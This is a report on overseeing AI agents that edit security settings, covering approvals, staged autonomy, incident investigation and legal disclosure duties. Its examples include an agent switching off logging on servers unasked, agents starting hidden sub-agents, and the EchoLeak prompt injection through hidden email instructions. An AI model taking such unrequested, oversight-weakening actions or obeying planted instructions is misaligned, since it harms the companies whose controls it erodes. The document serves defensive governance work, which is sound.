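Some effects of a change also can't be reversed, however well the company has rehearsed. In the uptime example, a company can switch updates back on, but that won't repair a server attacked while they were off. Deleted firewall logs are lost unless another copy exists. Gekker and colleagues suggest that some agents could make tentative changes before approval and undo them if the reviewer refuses. That suits changes whose effects can be undone, but any other change needs approval first.

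### Widening autonomy in stages

Most companies will want to let an agent do more than propose changes if it performs well. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend increasing an agent's access and independence gradually, and continuing to evaluate it to decide whether to extend or reduce them. For security settings, an agent would naturally start by reading them, then propose changes, then make changes that a person has approved, and finally make a few narrow, reversible changes on its own.

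OpenAI describes a check for companies to make before each expansion of what an agent may do. The company should write down how the agent could plausibly fail or be abused, what could influence its decisions and which actions still need approval. It should also test the safeguards under realistic conditions, for example by putting malicious instructions in a document the agent will read. Monitoring and recovery have to keep working after the expansion.

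Neither guide gives a pass mark, and a good record can prove less than it seems to. If an agent makes 300 proposals in a row without a harmful one, its true rate of harmful proposals could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that makes 400 changes a day would make about four harmful ones daily. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 proposals in a row without a harmful one. These calculations hold only if reviewers would have recognised every harmful proposal and future work resembles past work.

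Default settings also affect how quickly an agent gains independence, so a company should check them. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether the Conditional Access agent creates report-only rules by default. One page implies that it does, but according to the settings page, it cannot until the customer allows it.

A company should review an agent again when the assumptions behind its approval change. OpenAI's triggers for a new review are new tools, new access to data, more autonomy and a different computing environment. Some of these changes happen without anyone at the company deciding on them. For example, a software update may let a connector edit data that it could previously only read. OpenAI advises blocking the new action until its owner has reviewed it. The agencies also recommend testing agents under model changes, so a new version of the underlying model is another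 sensible trigger.

Permissions can also be risky in combination. A company might approve one tool that reads sensitive records and, months later, another that sends messages outside the company, without anyone considering that the agent could now send those records to a stranger. The agencies would also look closely at cases in which an agent hits a limit or a person refuses its request. One refusal may mean little, but repeated refusals suggest that the agent's task or permissions are wrong.

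### An example: excluding a folder from virus scanning

A hypothetical manufacturer uses an agent to find out why its servers run slowly. The agent discovers that nightly backups on 40 finance servers take six hours because endpoint protection scans every file the backup program writes. It decides to propose an exclusion, a setting that makes the scanner skip certain files. Companies often need exclusions, but a bad one may let malicious software go unnoticed in the excluded folder on every server it covers.

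To make the request, the agent first signs in under its own identity. The identity system finds it in the inventory, which lists its purpose as diagnosing slow servers and its owner as the head of server operations. The system then issues a credential that lasts fifteen minutes and lets the agent read the current exclusions and file a proposal. The agent has no permission to edit the exclusion list.

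The agent first proposes excluding the entire data drive. The endpoint-management system rejects this because a fixed company rule prohibits excluding whole drives, folders where ordinary staff can save files, and any folder the agent uses. The rejection message includes the rule, so the agent narrows its request to a single backup folder. The company also requires a reason, an expiry date 30 days away, steps for reversing the change, and a trial on two servers before the change is applied to the other 38.

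The revised proposal passes the fixed rules, but the company requires a person to review any exclusion that covers more than ten machines. The system saves the exact request and holds it. An endpoint engineer from outside the owner's team opens it and sees the current and proposed settings side by side, the folder, and the list of servers. She phones the backup team to check the agent's assumption that the folder holds only backups, then approves the request.

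A separate deployment program applies the saved request to the first two servers. It then reads the setting back from both to confirm that it matches what the engineer approved, and places a harmless test file outside the excluded folder to check that the scanner still catches threats there.

On the third day, another monitoring tool reports an unfamiliar program starting from the excluded folder. The company had chosen this in advance as a trigger for rollback. The deployment program restores the previous list of exclusions, cancels the change on the remaining 38 servers and suspends the agent's right to file proposals. Restoring the list doesn't remove anything that arrived during those three days, so the security team still has to scan the folder and find out where the program came from and whether the agent was involved.

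A company could assemble much of this from existing products, but the details would differ. In Intune, the account that filed the request also completes it after approval, so the agent's account would need permission to make the change. The approval requirement also covers only some types of setting. Among configuration policies, it applies to those managed through Intune's settings catalog, so the company would have to confirm that its exclusions are managed there.

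### What review costs

Suppose the same agent, working across the whole company, files 400 proposals a day. At three minutes each, reviewing them takes 20 hours, a full day's work for two and a half people. The company could instead use automatic rules to pick out the riskiest proposals and send only those to people.

| Share sent to people | Proposals reviewed | Time needed | Left to automatic rules |
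|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 400 | 20 hours | 0 |
| 25% | 100 | 5 hours | 300 |
| 5% | 20 | 1 hour | 380 |

Sending 5% of proposals to people reduces the review work to an hour a day, but automatic rules then decide the other 380 without anyone looking at them. The harm to the company depends on how well the rules choose which proposals to send. Suppose four of each day's 400 proposals are harmful. A random 5% sample would catch one about every five days. Rules that send three of the four to a person are much better, but they could still let through around 30 harmful changes a month.

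The company also loses judgement that is hard to write into rules. Fifty exclusions might each look harmless but together leave most of a server unscanned. Someone who read all of them might notice, but if a rule is applied to one proposal at a time, all fifty would pass. Whoever writes the rules is in effect deciding 380 proposals a day, so a change to the rules should get at least as much scrutiny as a change to any one exclusion.

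There is little published evidence on how well such rules work. In Pan and Hou's work-order system, 20 of the 85 tools available to agents require approval, and the risk rating rises when an action affects more than ten items or can't be undone. Over four weeks and 1,247 actions that changed something, Pan and Hou counted 23 cases (fewer than 2%) in which the rules raised the rating unnecessarily, which suggests that the rules waste little of the reviewers' time. They don't report how many risky actions the rules let through, which matters more for security settings.

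Reviewing every action isn't necessarily safer, since 20 careful reviews might catch more problems than 400 hurried ones. Gekker and colleagues warn that people who spend their days approving actions they did not start will tire and begin to rubber-stamp them. They expect reviewers' attention to be the bottleneck in these systems, and want requests designed so that a person can quickly find the riskiest part.

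Approval requirements that slow down routine work also create pressure for exceptions. When Microsoft extended Intune's approval requirement to automated changes to apps, some updates began to fail, according to Patch My PC, which sells patching software. An exclusion for trusted automation kept the updates running. This was a sensible fix, since delayed updates are also a security risk. However, anyone who takes over the trusted automation can change those apps without a second person's approval.

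A company can check its automatic rules by reviewing a random sample of the resulting decisions. Reviewing 20 of the 380 each day would take another hour. Each decision would then have a one in 19 chance of review, so if one harmful change got through every day, reviewers would find the first after about 19 days on average. That is too slow to prevent the harm, but the company would learn that its rules need work.

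The company may save reviewers' time by capping how many proposals the agent files and grouping those for the same change. If 100 of the 400 are for the same exclusion on different machines, one review can cover them all, and the reviewer can spend ten minutes on it instead of three. A mistake in that review would reach 100 machines at once, which is a reason to apply the exclusion to two machines first.

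## How companies investigate an agent incident

Some harmful changes will get past even careful limits, and the company then has to work out what happened. At a hypothetical retailer, an engineer asks an operations agent at six on a Friday evening to stop the disk alarms on the payment servers. Log files are filling the disks, so the agent switches off logging on twelve servers, and the alarms stop. At eight on Monday morning, a security analyst notices that those servers have sent no records for 62 hours.

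### What counts as an incident

Suppose an AI agent switches off logging over a weekend, and the analyst who investigates finds valid credentials, no malicious software and servers that kept working. Security teams mostly look for intruders, so an analyst who sees no sign of one might switch logging back on and close the ticket. Formal definitions of an incident cover more than intrusions. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, presents the standard definition, which covers anything that "actually or imminently" puts information or systems in jeopardy. Under US federal law, the danger must arise without lawful authority, or the event must break a law or a security policy. The actions of an agent with valid permissions can meet neither condition if the company's policy never mentions logging settings.

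OpenAI's definition suits agents better. It covers a failure or misuse that "creates, or could plausibly create, an unauthorized effect". The retailer's event qualifies because nobody authorised the loss of logging. The words "could plausibly" extend the definition to near misses. If the servers had refused the change, the company would still want to know why the agent attempted it.

Treating every refused request as an incident would swamp the security team. A workable compromise is to open an incident when a refused action would have done serious harm, or when only luck or one last safeguard prevented it. The team can review the other refusals in bulk and look for patterns.

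Other definitions would classify the retailer's event differently. The OECD uses "AI incident" only for events that lead to actual harm, such as injury, damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, and calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard". The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Incident Response Playbook Template* covers events that make an AI system less secure or accurate, break the rules it must follow, or stop it working properly. This definition doesn't require an intruder, but it concerns damage to the AI system more than damage the system causes.

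Differences like these may explain some of the wide variation in survey results. In Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 47% of respondents reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year. *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the same organisation got 65% in a survey of 418 people for Token Security. The data security company Rubrik supported a study of more than 800 decision-makers that put the share with a "disruptive agent-related incident" at 98%, according to AAP. All the companies in that study run agents in live systems, which would also push the number up.

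### Stopping the agent and revoking its access

OpenAI divides the response into four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. Stopping comes first because the agent may still be running. If the retailer's agent checks for disk alarms every hour, it could switch logging off again soon after the analyst restores it.

The analyst has to end the agent's task and revoke its credentials. If she only ends the task, another program could use the credentials to keep applying the change to more servers. Revoking the credentials alone doesn't stop a job already under way. She then has to check that the servers' settings have stopped changing. She also has to look for other agents, because the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agents may start secondary tasks or create sub-agents that operators can't always see.

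OpenAI advises responders to remove the narrowest risky capability so that useful work can continue. At the retailer, this might mean revoking only the agent's right to edit logging settings. But the analyst has to know which capability is at fault, and in the first few minutes she can't be sure that nobody has hijacked the agent. Stopping everything and restoring functions later is safer for an agent that can change security settings. Someone then has to check for half-finished work, since the agent could have left some servers on the old settings and others on the new ones.

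Software can take some of these steps faster than a person. OpenAI would limit automatic responses to containment steps the company has approved in advance, and leave serious or ambiguous incidents to people.

Responders also need to save records before they expire or change. The *Incident Response Playbook for Agent Systems*, an open template from agent-axiom, lists what to keep from the first minutes, including the decisions that let the action through, any stored memory the agent read or modified, and identifiers for the session, the agent and any approval. According to the playbook, a review without these records becomes "reconstruction from memory".

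### What investigators need to know

Much of the investigation comes down to five questions.

| Question | Where to find the answer | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Who started the task? | The task record, with the requester's identity | An engineer, at six on Friday |
| Which agent acted? | The agent's own identity and its model version | The operations agent, on a model new that week |
| Under what permission? | The credential and the rules in force at the time | A role copied from the engineer's, which covers logging settings |
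| What changed? | The settings before and after, from the servers' own records | Logging went off on twelve servers |
| Who approved it? | The approval record, or the rule that let the action through | Nobody, because only deleting logs needed approval |

The evidence about an agent incident is spread across several systems. According to OpenAI, the gateway that handles access requests can show what the agent attempted and with what authority, while endpoint records show the state of the machine. Records from the agent's harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, can help explain why it acted. OpenAI wants companies to link these records so that responders can tell a blocked attempt from a completed change.

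*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adds another source of evidence, the model's reasoning trace, which is the text the model writes while working out what to do. The trace may contain the false assumption that led to the mistake. But it isn't always a faithful account of how the model reached its decision, so investigators should treat it as a lead and check it against what the agent did.

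Companies need their own copies of what an agent read, because some evidence disappears quickly. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the developer stored nothing. If a company discovers a changed rule two months later, the provider may have no record left. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, notes that if hidden instructions on a web page diverted the agent, the page may have changed or vanished by the time anyone looks.

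Keeping complete logs creates a privacy problem because prompts can contain personal data and passwords. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests storing redacted text, or a hash of the prompt along with the time, user and model. A hash is a short code calculated from the text. Investigators can use it to confirm that a prompt they already have is the original, but they can't use it to read an unknown prompt. Redacted text is therefore more useful for an agent that can edit security settings.

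The retailer's servers also recorded nothing for 62 hours over the weekend, so the lack of suspicious entries isn't evidence that there was no attack. *Diviner* (2026), a paper on AI agents that diagnose faults in large computer systems, similarly warns that a timeout or partial response isn't evidence that a symptom is absent. The analyst has to look for signs of an attack elsewhere, for example in firewall records or the payment system's transaction history.

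### Why the records may not explain what happened

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners treat accountability as a separate risk. In one of their scenarios, several agents work together to approve payments or update records, and they make an error. One agent plans the work, another retrieves information and a third carries out the plan. Each has only the information for its own part, and their logs are stored in different places. Investigators therefore struggle to tell which agent or design choice caused the error, or even to show that the company followed its own rules.

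More logging doesn't always help. The agencies say that agents produce very large logs, often repetitive and loosely structured, and that tools may act where the company isn't monitoring. They recommend keeping a single log of everything agents send to one another and using independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system records.

A complete log can also mislead investigators. In another scenario, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, then uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The audit log looks legitimate because a trusted agent performed every step. Valid credentials therefore don't rule out an intruder, and the retailer's analyst also has to examine what the agent read before it acted.

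Engineers often confirm the cause of an ordinary software fault by repeating the conditions and watching the fault recur. An agent may act differently on an identical request, because the model's output varies and its surroundings have changed. Suppose the retailer's agent switches off logging in one out of every 50 runs. Investigators who repeat the request 20 times have a two-thirds chance of missing the fault. They would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Ezell and colleagues say a faithful reconstruction also needs the same model version and computing environment, which the developer may no longer offer.

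### Setting the severity

OpenAI bases severity on the harm an agent has done and the harm it could still do. Responders ask what changed, what remains active and whether other agents have the same weakness. Microsoft's *Incident Response Workflow* for agents sorts incidents into four levels, P0 to P3.

The retailer's incident left twelve servers without records for a weekend. But if the agent's role covers all 900 of the company's servers, and three other teams have given their agents the same role, the incident deserves a high rating until someone has removed the permission everywhere. Meta appears to have reasoned similarly in March 2026, when it gave its second-highest rating to an incident in which it found no misuse of data.

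It makes sense for a company to rate an incident's actual and possible harm separately and use the higher rating to decide how quickly to respond. Rating only actual harm would give even dangerous near misses the lowest priority, while any slip by an agent with administrator rights would count as an emergency if the company rated only possible harm. The company should revise both ratings as evidence arrives, even before the full review is finished, because some legal reporting deadlines are shorter than an investigation.

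### Finding the cause

People at the retailer soon offer three explanations, all of them right. The team that runs the agent blames user error, because the engineer asked the agent to stop the alarms when he wanted more disk space. The engineer blames the agent, because it silenced a warning by switching off something the company needed. The security team blames excessive permissions, because an agent that handles disk alarms didn't need to edit logging settings.

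The label determines who has to make changes. If the retailer records user error, it may train its engineers and leave the agent as it was. If it records excess permissions, the identity team would have to fix them. If it records agent error, the work would fall to the agent's owner and perhaps the model's developer. The label can also determine whether the company counts the event as an AI incident, which was an issue in Amazon's dispute with the press over the cause of an outage. Whoever writes the review has some incentive to choose a label that gives the work to another team.

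Ezell and colleagues propose sorting causes into three categories. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, standing instructions and harness. Contextual factors are the conditions the agent met during the incident, such as the task's wording, the available tools and the information it found. Cognitive errors are the agent's failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out an action correctly. The term describes visible behaviour and doesn't assume a human-like mind. An incident can have causes in all three categories, with system and contextual factors leading to the cognitive error that most directly caused the harm.

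These categories are too broad to show which team should make a repair. The engineer's wording and the agent's excess permissions are both contextual, but different teams would have to fix them. There is also no category specifically for management decisions. Aviation investigators use a scheme with four levels: the unsafe act, its preconditions, supervision and the organisation's own practices. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls aviation the gold standard for this reason, and says investigators should also ask how a product's design shaped the user's understanding of the agent. For example, if the retailer's agent had a button marked "resolve alarm", the engineer's request looks less like a mistake.

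The retailer could instead list every contributing cause, and ask of each whether the incident would have happened without it.

| Contributing cause | Would fixing it have prevented the gap in the logs? | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer asked for silence, not disk space | Perhaps | Operations |
| The agent treated the alarm as the problem | Yes, this time | The agent's owner and the developer |
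| The agent's role covered logging settings | Yes | Identity team |
| Approval rules covered deleting logs but not switching logging off | Yes, if the reviewer had refused | Security engineering |
| No alert fired when the servers went silent | No, but the gap could have lasted minutes | Security operations |
| Managers put the agent to work before anyone reviewed its role | Probably | The risk owner |

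Removing the permission is the most dependable fix because it works however the engineer phrases a request and however the agent interprets it. If the review had recorded only user error, the agent would probably still have that permission. But recording only excess permissions would have left the agent treating alarms as things to silence, and it may have permission to silence others.

A long list of causes can leave no one responsible, because a cause that six teams share may get attention from none of them. The retailer can guard against this by giving each repair a named owner and a deadline, and by leaving out any that would not have changed the incident or how long it lasted.

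A company can decide whether an event counts as an agent incident without deciding who was most at fault. The simplest rule is to count any event that an agent's action helped cause. Meta's incident would count, even though an employee made the change on the agent's advice. But as agents do more of a company's work, they will play some part in most incidents, so the count will rise even if agents become safer. Comparing the count with the number of actions agents take would partly correct for this.

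The company using an agent often can't establish the system factors by itself. For example, EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed an attacker to extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public information whether Copilot had misclassified the hidden commands as the user's, or had classified them as malicious and followed them anyway. These failures might need different fixes, and telling them apart would require logs and reasoning traces that the public advisories left out.

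Developers, too, are sometimes unsure what caused a problem. When an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, the company could say only that several changes, which had each seemed beneficial, may have combined to cause it. *Diviner* notes that some incidents never get a definitive root cause. Reviewers should be able to record a cause as unknown and list the evidence that would establish it.

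The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST) for finding system-wide causes. Investigators using it study how people, software and safeguards interacted, because each part may have worked as designed. At the retailer, the identity system accepted a valid role and the approval system applied its rules correctly, but there was a gap in how the two worked together.

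### Letting the agent resume

OpenAI wants companies to write down, for every agent in production, who responds to an incident, how to stop the agent and the conditions for restarting it. It doesn't specify who should approve the restart. The agent's owner has an interest in getting it running again, so they shouldn't decide alone.

In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, Zorz (2026) quotes Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, a security vendor. Nandakumara thinks the business leader who approved the agent's use should be responsible for the outcome, and the CISO for the agent's limits and how quickly the company can stop it. Under that division, both would have to agree to a restart. The business leader would judge whether the remaining risk is worth taking, and the CISO would judge whether the new limits work.

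At the retailer, they might ask for evidence that logging is on again everywhere and that the agent's new role can't turn it off. They might also want the agent tested with full disks and an equally vague request. The security team should issue new credentials in case someone copied the old ones. The agent could then return with permission only to propose changes, since the agencies advise companies to reduce an agent's autonomy after failures. The case for that restriction is stronger if the cause is still unknown.

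### What companies do in practice

Published templates give some idea of what reviews contain. Microsoft's template has a timeline from detection to resolution, sections on what went well and badly, a table that gives each follow-up task an owner and a due date, and a checklist for new rules and tests. Its single "Root Cause" field could lead a reviewer to name only one cause, although the reviewer can list others under what went wrong. agent-axiom's *Postmortem Template for Agent Systems* has separate entries for the risky action and for whether it had a real effect, so it works for near misses. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) includes sample playbooks and a chart of who is responsible for what. We can't tell from the templates how many companies use them, or how well.

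Surveys roughly indicate whether companies could carry out such a review. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) asked about tracing agents' actions, and ISACA (2026), a professional body for IT auditors and security staff, asked about investigating and halting AI systems. *The 35% Problem* (Wondrasek, 2026) cites a survey by Kiteworks, which sells data security software.

| Reported by | Respondents and date | Sponsor or commentator | Finding |
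|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | 285 IT and security professionals, September and October 2025 | Strata Identity paid for it | 28% can reliably trace agents' actions to a person or system everywhere |
| Zorz | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, published October 2026 | An Illumio executive commented | 49% can see and audit every action an agent takes |
| ISACA | More than 3,400 professionals, published March 2026 | ISACA's own poll | 43% are highly confident they could investigate and explain a serious AI incident |
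| Wondrasek | 225 security leaders, published in a 2026 forecast | Kiteworks' own survey | 60% lack basic controls to stop a misbehaving agent quickly |

Survey answers depend heavily on how a question is worded. In the survey Zorz reports, 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but 49% said they could audit every action. Strata, Illumio and Kiteworks sell products that address the weaknesses these surveys found. ISACA sells training and credentials, and its questions covered AI systems in general.

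In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, while 32% thought they could do it within an hour. The survey also found that 39% didn't know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI. Some of their colleagues may know, but that is little help if the person on duty during an incident doesn't.

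American Banker's headline *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* can make banks look less prepared than the underlying survey shows. In the first half of 2026, Wolters Kluwer asked 230 US bankers which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared for. Kill switches got 34% of the answers and reporting AI failures to regulators got 38%, which add up to the headline's 72%. A bank can have a kill switch and still consider it the weakest part of its preparations.

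Response times are also long. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an average of 15 hours for detection and response, from a survey of 600 CISOs by Trellix, another security vendor.

Drills would give a company better evidence than survey answers, but few companies seem to run them. Mascellino (2026), in *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*, reports that 71% of organisations have held no exercises for AI incidents and only 3% have mature, formal instructions for handling them. These exercises cover events such as data leaks and AI-assisted phishing, so even companies that hold them may never have practised stopping an agent. OpenAI recommends drills before an agent gets broad autonomy, including one for a compromised capability and one for an attempted transfer of sensitive data. The retailer could add its own drill by switching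 off logging on a test server on a Friday evening and timing how long someone takes to notice, stop the agent and revoke its credentials.

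## When the law requires disclosure

No general law requires companies to report an incident just because an AI agent was involved. The duties come from laws on securities, banking, critical infrastructure, privacy and AI, and most of their drafters were thinking of hackers, outages or leaked data. Some legal deadlines expire within a day, long before a company has worked out why its agent made a change.

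A hypothetical case shows how differently these laws apply to the same event. A US bank listed in New York has a licensed subsidiary in Frankfurt that serves customers in several EU countries. At 2 a.m. on a Monday, the bank's operations agent switches off logging on 4,000 machines, including servers that process European payments. The agent's role allows the change, but nobody asked for it. At 8 a.m., an analyst notices and turns logging back on. Payments run normally throughout, and the bank knows of no data loss.

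EU financial law almost certainly requires the bank to record and classify the event, and may well require it to report the event to its German supervisor. Whether the bank must also tell investors, US bank regulators or a data protection authority depends on facts it won't have at eight o'clock. The main US infrastructure law is not yet in force, and the AI laws don't cover this event.

### Who must report, and how quickly

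Companies with shares listed in the United States announce important events on Form 8-K, under rules set by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) is a US federal law. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers financial firms, the NIS2 directive covers other important sectors, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover the largest and most capable AI models, known as frontier models.

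| Law | Who must report | Trigger | First deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | US-listed companies, except most foreign ones | A material cybersecurity incident | Four business days after deciding it is material | The SEC, in a public filing |
| US bank notification rule | Federally supervised banks | An incident that materially disrupts the bank, or probably will | 36 hours after deciding that one has occurred | The bank's main federal regulator |
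| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | Critical-infrastructure organisations that the final rule covers | A substantial cyber incident or a ransom payment | 72 hours after reasonably believing it occurred, or 24 hours after paying | CISA, the US cyber security agency |
| DORA | EU financial firms | A major computer-related incident | Four hours after classifying it as major, normally within 24 hours of learning of it | The national financial supervisor |
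| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors | A significant incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | The national incident response team or cyber authority |
| GDPR | Organisations that decide how personal data is used | A personal data breach, unless risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after learning of it | The data protection authority |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | The national market surveillance authority |
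| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California's emergency services office, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | A safety incident | 72 hours | A new office in New York's financial regulator |

Most of these deadlines start running when the company learns or decides something, rather than when the agent acts. A bank that took a month to notice the missing logs might therefore still report on time, but it would have to explain to its supervisor why it took so long to notice.

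### Whether a permitted action can be unauthorised

According to the legal publisher JD Supra, the SEC's rule applies only to an "unauthorized occurrence", or a series of related ones, that jeopardises a company's systems or the information on them. The bank's agent had a valid role that covered logging settings, and every system accepted its commands. If valid permission makes an action authorised, the bank has no cybersecurity incident to assess under this rule, regardless of the damage.

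A company may have to disclose a security incident even if no attacker was involved. In the release adopting its disclosure rule, the SEC (2023) wrote, "In general, we believe that an accidental occurrence is an unauthorized occurrence" (quoted in Casey, *SEC Disclosure Rule Covers Accidental Data Loss*). The SEC's example is a company that accidentally makes customer data accessible to people who don't have permission to see it. That company would have to assess whether the exposure was material.

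Casey, writing on the site of a company that sells data backup, takes the passage to cover accidental data loss as well. Applying it to the bank's agent requires a further inference, because outsiders gain unauthorized access in the SEC's example and nobody is known to have done so at the bank. The agent also did what it set out to do, so the event was an accident only from the bank's point of view. The passage explains the rule but isn't part of its text, so a court could give it less weight than the definition.

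The best support for a narrow reading comes from a different area of law, computer crime. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer with a valid login took money to look up a number plate in a police database. The Supreme Court held that, despite his corrupt purpose, he had not exceeded his authorised access under the main federal computer crime law, because he was entitled to use that part of the database. A company could argue by analogy that its agent was entitled to change logging settings, and that making a bad change did not remove the entitlement.

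The analogy is weak because the court was interpreting a criminal statute with its own definition of exceeding access, and it worried about turning millions of ordinary computer users into criminals. A disclosure rule exists to inform investors and doesn't make misusing a login a crime. The narrow reading would also reward carelessness, because a company that gave its agents administrator rights over everything would have almost no unauthorised events to report.

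A better approach is to ask what a person with authority over the setting decided. If the bank's head of operations had told the agent to switch off logging on these machines for six hours of maintenance, the change would be authorised, even if it was unwise. If an engineer had asked the agent to free up disk space, the engineer would have authorised the task but not this way of doing it, and the SEC's passage on accidents would fit reasonably well. Nobody at the bank made any such request, so the bank's case for calling the event authorised is weaker still. The hardest cases will be vague requests from people with the authority to make them, such as "do whatever it takes to stop the alarms".

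CIRCIA raises a similar question because it also requires that the danger arise "without lawful authority". It excludes events that someone causes in good faith at the specific request of the system's owner. This exclusion suits security testers hired to break in. A company might try to apply it to an agent that was following an engineer's request, but it would have to show that the request was specific and that an agent can count as the "entity" that received it.

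European disclosure rules mostly don't depend on whether the agent had valid permissions. DORA covers events "unplanned by the financial entity", so the agent's permissions don't matter. The GDPR covers accidental losses of personal data as well as unlawful ones. NIS2's definition of an incident doesn't mention authority, and organisations must state in their first warning whether they suspect a malicious or unlawful act, which suggests that other incidents count too. The dispute over valid permissions is therefore mainly American. No court or regulator appears to have settled it for a company's own AI agent.

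### Telling investors

If the bank accepts that the event was a cybersecurity incident, it then has to decide whether the incident was material. Gerding (2023), then the SEC official in charge of company disclosures, explained that a company must disclose a material incident within four business days of determining that it is material. The filing describes the important aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its material effects on the company. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Adopts New Rules on Cybersecurity Disclosure for Public Companies* describes the requirement to assess materiality without unreasonable delay after discovering an incident. A company therefore can't put off the deadline by declining to decide. A separate annual disclosure covers how the company manages cyber risk.

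Materiality is the ordinary test for disclosure in US securities law. JD Supra reports that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in making an investment decision, or if it would significantly alter the "total mix" of public information. Materiality depends on the company, so an incident that is material for one bank might be trivial for another.

US courts weigh the probability of an uncertain event against the size of its effect. Suppose the bank earns $4 billion a year, and its investigators estimate a 1% chance that an intruder exploited the six hours and a likely cost of $500 million if one did. The expected loss is $5 million, or 0.125% of annual profit, which would change few investors' minds.

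But the calculation leaves out other factors that Gerding (2024) reminded companies to consider: harm to their reputation, competitiveness and relationships with customers and suppliers, as well as possible lawsuits and regulatory action. A bank depends heavily on its supervisors' confidence. If a regulator responded by restricting the bank's use of automation or delaying an acquisition, that could matter far more to shareholders than the missing logs.

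On the facts known on Monday morning, the incident probably isn't material. Evidence of an intruder would quickly change that assessment, and evidence that the agent had done this before might change it too. Cooley's *SEC Adopts Comprehensive Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* (2023) reports that the SEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident includes a series of related unauthorised occurrences, so a company may have to assess several small events together.

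That could matter for agents, because one excessive permission or one recurring model behavior can produce many small events. The SEC's examples concern attackers, such as several groups exploiting the same flaw. If the bank found eleven earlier gaps in its logs, all caused by the same agent in the same way, it would be hard to argue that they were unrelated. The twelve minor gaps together might still be immaterial, but the bank would have to consider what they implied about its controls.

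If the bank decided on Wednesday that the incident was material, it would have to file by the following Tuesday. Cooley notes that a company missing some of the required information may say so in the filing, then amend it within four business days of obtaining the information. The bank could delay publication only if the US Attorney General determined that disclosure would create a substantial risk to national security or public safety. That seems unlikely here, unless the filing would reveal a weakness that many banks shared and had not fixed.

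A European bank with a New York listing would usually use Form 6-K instead, which covers material information the bank publishes or has to publish elsewhere. A confidential report to a supervisor doesn't trigger this requirement. If the bank's shares also traded in the EU, it would have to consider the Market Abuse Regulation, which requires companies to publish inside information that would probably move their share price significantly.

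In May 2025, banking and securities trade groups petitioned the SEC to rescind Item 1.05 and the matching requirement for foreign companies. Their main complaint was that early public disclosure can help attackers and conflict with confidential reports to the authorities. The SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* page collects responses to the petition. The SEC does not appear to have proposed a repeal by December 2026, so the rule still applies.

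### Telling US regulators

The bank's federal regulators set a shorter deadline. Since 2022, banks have had to notify their main federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious enough computer incident has occurred. The incident must have actually harmed a system or its information, but it can count whether or not anyone was authorised, so the agent's valid role doesn't exempt the bank from reporting. The harm must also have materially disrupted services to a large share of the bank's customers, or threaten to do so, though disruption to a major business line or a threat to national financial stability can count instead.

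The missing logs arguably harmed the availability of information, but payments continued and customers noticed nothing, so the bank probably doesn't have to notify its regulator. If it shut down its payment servers on Monday afternoon to search them for intruders, the shutdown could cause enough disruption to require a notice. Even if no notice is required, a bank would probably call its regulator, since examiners are likely to ask about the incident later.

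CIRCIA would add a requirement to report incidents to CISA, but the detailed rule is not yet final. CISA proposed it in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline to complete it. In July 2026, the agency expected to finish by September (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). It instead sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and the review was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

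The draft final rule is not public. The law firm Wiley notes in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that it is unclear how far CISA changed the proposal after companies objected to its scope, triggers and burden. The 2024 proposal would have covered roughly 300,000 organisations, including many banks. An incident would have counted as substantial if it seriously reduced the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems, affected their safety, or disrupted the organisation's business. Unauthorised access through a compromised supplier would also have counted.

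Under that proposal, the bank would probably not have had to report six hours of missing logs. Congress also excluded events that put systems in imminent danger without actually jeopardising them, so CIRCIA's definition of an incident is narrower than the standard federal one. If a firewall blocked an agent's dangerous command, the near miss would be worth investigating, but the company would not have to report it under this law.

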